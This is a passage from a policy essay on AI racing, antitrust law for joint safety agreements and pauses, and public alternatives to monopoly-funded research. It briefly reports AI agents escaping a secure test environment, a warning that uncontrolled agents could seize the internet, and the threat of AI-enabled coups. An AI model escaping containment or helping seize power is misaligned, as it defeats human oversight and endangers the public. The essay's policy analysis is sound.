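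A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. Slightly more caution helps a team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. It also lowers the team's chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and losing to an equally cautious rival costs the team e × s. The team is in balance when 1/n = e × s/μ, which gives

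s = μ/(n × e)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster, 1 − s, when μ = 1.

| Teams | High enmity (e = 1) | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. But when enmity is high, merging two of five teams lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%, while halving enmity among the five lowers it to 60%. Better relations between developers can therefore reduce risk more than a modest increase in concentration would.

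In the model, teams also take more risks when they know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. Developers that share test results for safety reasons may therefore increase the risk by revealing how close the race is.

Several assumptions limit how far the model applies to antitrust. The first team to finish wins the only prize and keeps it permanently, whereas AI developers have repeatedly overtaken each other. If the leader's methods spread quickly, finishing first is worth less, so teams have less reason to cut corners. The model also assumes that precaution only slows a team down, though in practice a reputation for safety can win customers.

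In the model, a team without rivals takes every precaution because it loses nothing by waiting. A real monopolist, however, still has investors who want revenue, and its customers can't leave if it is careless. Chinese developers also count as teams, so a merger between two California developers removes only one competitor from a worldwide race.

### The danger of concentrated control

Having fewer developers would also leave fewer people in control of the most powerful systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. People who attempt coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The danger is greatest when one group has capabilities that nobody else can match, because a rival developer with a similar system could help detect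 or resist a coup.

Whether concentration makes AI safer therefore depends on whether accidents or abuse of power is the greater danger. Governments can reduce racing in other ways, such as requiring every developer to pass the same tests, but they have fewer ways to restrain a single developer on which their own armed forces and agencies depend. That is a good reason not to accept concentration as a safety measure while several developers are still close to the lead.

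### Which agreements the law permits

Permitting a safety agreement differs from leaving a dominant company's market power alone, because the agreement lets separate companies cooperate on safety while they compete on everything else. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade, governs such agreements.

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering their justification. Felstead (2025) examines how the two standards might apply to AI developers.

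| Joint activity | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models or reporting safety incidents | Low, probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Setting technical standards for safety | Usually low, under the rule of reason |
| Exchanging release dates, prices or customer data | Higher, because it can help companies collude |
| Agreeing to pause or slow development | Highest, possibly illegal per se |

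In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. A safety standard would carry more antitrust risk if it set a minimum price for safe models or excluded a competitor for no technical reason.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead compares four versions. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

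Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works best when developers make firm commitments, check on each other and penalise anyone who cheats, but that these features are also the clearest proof of an agreement.

A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI may be different, because a disaster would mostly harm people who never bought the product. A company would still have to weigh years of litigation and possible damages of three times the harm.

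### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. In 1984 it passed a law to reassure companies that feared antitrust suits over joint research, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), as it is now called, does not exempt anyone from antitrust law. It makes three more limited changes:

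- Courts must judge joint research ventures and standard-setting bodies under the rule of reason.
- A venture that notifies the authorities in advance pays only actual damages if it loses, so $100 million of harm would cost it $100 million instead of $300 million.
- A venture that wins a damages case may recover its legal fees.

Two developers could probably use the Act to design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it probably does not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

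The Act also suits planned projects better than emergencies, because it protects ventures under a contract. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may want to call a competitor the same day, but Just Security says company lawyers are often unwilling to approve such contact. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and Meserole testified that they had not discussed how to counter it. The companies have an interest in making the law sound restrictive, but it is hard to see what they would gain by failing to protect their own models.

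### The call for a waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Support for a joint slowdown grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed a petition for an international system that could slow development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down. He warned that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*).

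Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. But Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described joint work already under way.

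Altman and Amodei may both be right, because the need for legal protection depends on what the companies do together. Altman's view fits joint testing, which is probably lawful already. Amodei has more reason to want protection if the companies' conversations lead to an agreement on how fast to develop new models.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the executives' public statements formed an illegal agreement to slow AI progress, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI did something similar about a week later, when it paused training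 after its agents escaped a secure test environment for the second time (Fortune).

News reports up to early December mention no ruling. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Public support for a rival's proposal is stronger evidence of an agreement, but the reported statements did not settle how much anyone would slow down, or when. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show a loss, since METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by autumn 2026. However, even a weak case could make other companies' lawyers more cautious.

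### Guidance or an exemption

The Trump administration has been hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, describing it as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

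Their suspicion has an economic basis. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they all agree to spend half as much, each saves $5 billion a year and may lose hardly any customers. The agreement would be profitable even if it did nothing for safety, so a company's willingness to sign it is weak evidence of its motives.

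Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks tried to separate the motives in a bill they introduced in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, including distillation by China, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. It would also protect companies that agree to delay developing or releasing a model, if they first notify the Justice Department. In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.

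That is a demanding test for a delay that also saves the companies money. But they would only have to notify the department, not get its approval, and the notices would be secret. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement, though customers might not know that one existed. A time limit and a published summary of each notice would make abuse easier to detect. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

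Most of the anonymous antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Several thought existing law could deal with genuine cooperation. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it expects to challenge a plan.

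Guidance would be useful now, because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have only since begun work on new ones. But guidance does not bind state authorities or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Review letters often take months to obtain.

The same limits appeared in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two authorities announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year. An article in Just Security uses this precedent to support the Schiff-Banks bill, though its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

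Developers probably need only clear guidance to test models jointly, but an agreed slowdown needs a law. Congress could protect voluntary agreements, as the bill would, or require every developer to pause when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. A requirement would remove most of the antitrust problem and also bind developers that refused to join an agreement. The government would decide when to slow down, whereas under the bill the leading companies would decide among themselves.

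## Other ways to pay for research

The fourth premise of the argument from research is that there is no cheaper way to pay for the research that rents now fund. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the money that passes from customers to shareholders counts as a cost. If it does, rents look like a very expensive way to fund research, but many economists would not count it.

### What research costs when rents pay for it

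Suppose market power lets a firm take 100 more from its customers than it could in a competitive market. The higher price deters some buyers, who would have valued the product at 10 more in total than it cost to supply. The firm spends 20 of the 100 on research that would not otherwise happen and gives the other 80 to its shareholders.

Customers lose 110 in total, or 5.5 for each 1 spent on research. But 80 of that goes to shareholders and 20 pays for the research. Only the remaining 10, from lost sales, goes to nobody, which is 0.5 for each 1 spent on research.

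Taxes cause waste too, because they change what people do. An income tax makes work less rewarding, for example, so some people work less. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, the guide US agencies use to weigh the costs and benefits of federal programmes, gives 25 cents per dollar raised as a reasonable estimate of this waste. The Biden administration replaced the 1992 circular in 2023, but the budget director reinstated it in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025).

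| To get 20 of research | Through rents | Through taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or taxpayers lose | 110 | 25 |
| Shareholders gain | 80 | 0 |
| Waste | 10 | 5 |
| Customers' or taxpayers' loss for each 1 of research | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| Waste for each 1 of research | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Taxes are cheaper on both measures here, but the second result depends on how much taxes waste. In *Marginal Excess Tax Burden as a Potential Cost Under E.O. 13771*, the Office of Management and Budget cites estimates from 6% to 50% of the money raised. At 50%, rents and taxes waste the same amount. The waste can also be much lower, since a tax on something harmful may do good in itself. Johansson and Kriström (2025), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, give the example of a tax on greenhouse gases.

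The result also depends on how much of the rent goes into extra research. If the firm spent 50 of its 100 on extra research instead of 20, the waste would be 0.2 for each 1 of that research, less than the waste from taxes at the 25-cent estimate. The two methods are equally wasteful when the firm spends 40.

Goettler and Gordon's simulation of Intel without AMD gives a rough idea of the amounts involved. As a monopolist, the simulated Intel spent about $3.4 billion a year more on research, while its customers were about $12 billion a year worse off, even after allowing for faster chips. Customers therefore lost about $3.50 for each extra dollar of research. Intel's profit rose by slightly more than customers lost, so the monopoly looks slightly better overall unless one counts the transfer from customers to Intel, which makes the research very expensive.

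There are good reasons to count at least part of the transfer from customers to shareholders as a cost. Shareholders are on average richer than customers, so a dollar probably does less for them. If a dollar to a shareholder does as much good as 90 cents to a customer, the transfer of 80 has a cost of 8, nearly as much as the lost sales. When the shareholders live abroad, the customers' country loses almost the whole 80. For example, when a British hospital overpays for cloud computing, most of the extra money goes to Americans.

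### Grants and government laboratories

A government can pay for research directly, through grants to universities or through its own laboratories. It can choose the subject and require the results to be public. The table compares spending on the main public programmes with spending by the large technology companies.

| Money for | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026, planned |
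| Alphabet's central AI research | $16.8 billion | 2025 |
| US research tax credit, all industries | $36.5 billion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| US federal AI research outside defence | $3.3 billion | Fiscal year 2025 |
| EU AI gigafactories, public share | Up to €10 billion | Several years |
| US National AI Research Resource, operations centre | $35 million | Five years |

The $3.3 billion figure comes from *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2021, a national commission recommended raising this spending to $16 billion by 2025. Alphabet alone now spends about that much on its central AI research.

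Public money is much more important in basic science. The United States spent about $993 billion on research and development in 2024, of which $145 billion went to basic research, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Business funded three-quarters of the total, but the federal government was the largest funder of basic research, providing $58.8 billion, or 40.6% (FASEB's *Washington Update*). It also paid for 52% of university research, according to the university association AAU. So public funding, the main alternative to monopoly rents, already exists on a large scale in basic science, where companies have the least reason to invest and where defenders of monopoly usually cite Bell Labs.

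The main weakness of public funding is politics. Company research budgets can also change suddenly, but not because of an election. The White House requested 6% less research funding for 2026 than it estimated for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, although Congress gave the main research agencies more than the president had requested. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the White House's 2027 proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut in research outside defence. Scientific American describes a hearing at which lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and discussed a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of other scientists, choose which research to fund.

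### Tax credits and prizes

A research tax credit lets companies choose the projects and pays part of the cost. Under the simpler version of the American credit, a company reduces its tax by 14% of its research spending above half its average for the previous three years. In *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*, the U.S. Treasury Department expects the credit's cost to rise from $36.5 billion in 2026 to $60 billion in 2035.

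Most of this money rewards research that companies would do anyway. Suppose a company that has been spending $100 million a year raises this to $120 million. It gets 14% of $70 million, or $9.8 million, but it would have got $7 million without any increase. The extra $20 million of research therefore earns it $2.8 million. It loses half of that over the next three years because its higher spending raises the average, which leaves a subsidy of only 7% on the extra research.

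Even a small subsidy can be worthwhile if companies respond strongly to it. If each dollar of credit leads to a dollar of extra research, the waste from taxes is 25 cents per dollar of research. If it leads to only 50 cents of extra research, the waste doubles to 50 cents, the same as for rents in the first example, and much of the credit goes to shareholders. The credit is also more useful to companies that already make large profits, because a start-up with losses owes little income tax and may have to wait years to use the credit in full.

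A funder that offers a prize doesn't have to pay for research that fails. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of desert, and no team finished. It offered $2 million the next year, and a team from Stanford won. Prizes for AI are still small by the industry's standards. The winner of DARPA's contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws received $4 million in 2025.

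The sponsor of a prize has to describe the goal in advance, which is easy for a desert race but almost impossible for an invention like the transformer. Entrants also have to pay for the work before they know whether they will win, so an expensive contest favours rich companies. The prize may not be what motivates them, either. A $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem had been available since 2000, but OpenAI is unlikely to have set 10,000 agents to work on it for the money.

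### Public computing

University researchers often have good ideas but no way to test them on a large model. Public computing programmes give them access to machines. The American one, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. It connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

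NAIRR is tiny compared with the companies' own research, and it partly depends on them. Its new operations centre receives $35 million, or $7 million a year, for coordination, training and support. Much of what researchers use comes from more than 25 private partners (NSF), including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive). The programme therefore spreads some of the benefit of private spending but could not easily replace that spending.

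Corrigan discusses a more ambitious idea, a cloud service that the government would own and run, competing with private providers as the US Postal Service does with FedEx. Unlike NAIRR, it would serve commercial AI developers and give them an alternative when a hyperscaler's terms were poor. That would put pressure on cloud prices, reducing rents while supporting research. Corrigan also suggests that governments fund open models, and models that need less computing power, on condition that researchers share the results. A company that rents out data centres has little reason to fund models that need less computing power.

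The EU is planning on a larger scale. It already has 19 "AI factories", which offer computing and support around its public supercomputers. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Governments would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The public money would buy computing time, so investors could count on a large customer from the start.

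Only about €1 billion of the total had firm backing when the call opened. Most of the public share must come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved one deadline to February 2027 because governments needed more time to approve their contributions. The sites should open within 18 months of the winners being chosen, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so most will probably not be running before the second half of 2028. They will also use American chips, so some of the money will go to Nvidia as economic rent.

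### Frontier models and neglected subjects

The best defence of rents is that public funding is too small and too slow to train frontier models. The $3.3 billion US federal budget for AI research outside defence would pay for about three training runs at GPT-5's estimated cost, with nothing left for the experiments that come first. A developer typically stays in the leading group for a few months, while the EU needs about two years to get from a call for bids to a working data centre. A government that tried to keep up would have to make very large, risky investments quickly, which legislatures do badly, perhaps rightly.

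This shows that governments could not easily replace private companies at the frontier, but not that the money has to come from market power. Anthropic's share offering raised about 25 times the federal figure from public investors.

Defenders of public funding have a good reply, which is that nobody outside a company can direct its rents to the research the public values most. DeepMind's managers chose to work on protein shapes, which benefited biologists everywhere, while Meta's managers chose virtual-reality headsets. Customers paid for both through the price of advertising but had no say in either. A government can choose to fund research on a rare disease, AI safety or cheaper models, and can require that the results be published.

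The small size of public AI research is also partly a choice. The tax credit costs about eleven times as much as federal AI research outside defence, and companies decide what to spend it on. Moving a fifth of the credit into grants would more than triple the federal AI research budget outside defence without new taxes, though companies would probably do somewhat less research of their own.

The fourth premise is therefore weakest for basic science and for subjects that companies neglect. It is more plausible for frontier training, although the cheaper alternative there is private investment rather than a government programme.

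### Tolerance in return for duties

Authorities could also choose not to break up a dominant firm and ask for something in return, such as licences to its technology, publication of its methods or access for outside researchers. The public would then get more for the rents it pays. The 1956 decree was roughly this kind of bargain, since it let AT&T keep its equipment business but opened its patents.

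Several writers want duties of this kind for AI, though not in exchange for leaving firms alone. Corrigan reviews proposals to make cloud providers' systems work together and to stop them from charging similar customers different prices, but also suggests separating the cloud businesses from the rest of their companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler's non-discrimination rules would apply to model developers regardless of what antitrust authorities did. Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, does propose conditional leniency in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, but for joint research between rivals.

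Authorities already make limited bargains. Judge Mehta did not break up Google but ordered it to share search data, and the CMA held back from investigating cloud services after Amazon and Microsoft promised to cut fees. These conditions help rivals and customers, but none requires a company to publish research or let scientists use its computers.

A duty to provide computing power would be the easiest to enforce, because an auditor can count the hours. If the four largest spenders gave outside researchers computing power worth 1% of their planned capital spending for 2026, the total would exceed $7 billion, over twice the federal AI research budget outside defence. NAIRR could distribute it, since it already matches researchers with companies' machines. The companies should not choose the researchers, because they would be tempted to leave out their critics.

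A duty to publish could require developers to describe their training methods a year after releasing a model. Developers would lose little to rivals, who usually catch up sooner than that, and university scientists would gain a lot. An auditor would need access to the developer's training records to check that the description was complete, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which details were too dangerous to release.

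A minimum level of research spending would be much harder to police. Alphabet already counts most of an employee compensation charge at Waymo as research, so a company could probably meet the minimum by relabelling other costs.

Authorities also need a way to get a company to agree. AT&T gave up its patents under threat of a breakup, but American judges have recently refused to order breakups, so a company now has less reason to offer much. Even in Britain, the CMA's powers over firms with strategic market status exist to protect customers and competition, so a general duty to publish research would probably need a new law.

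Companies would object that such duties reduce the reward for research, and a badly designed one could. But requiring them to publish after a short delay and share a small part of their computing power would take little from them. The more serious objection is that this kind of bargain leaves their market power in place, as the 1956 decree did in telephone equipment. It might also give universities that rely on a company's computers a reason to oppose its breakup, as the Defense Department opposed AT&T's.
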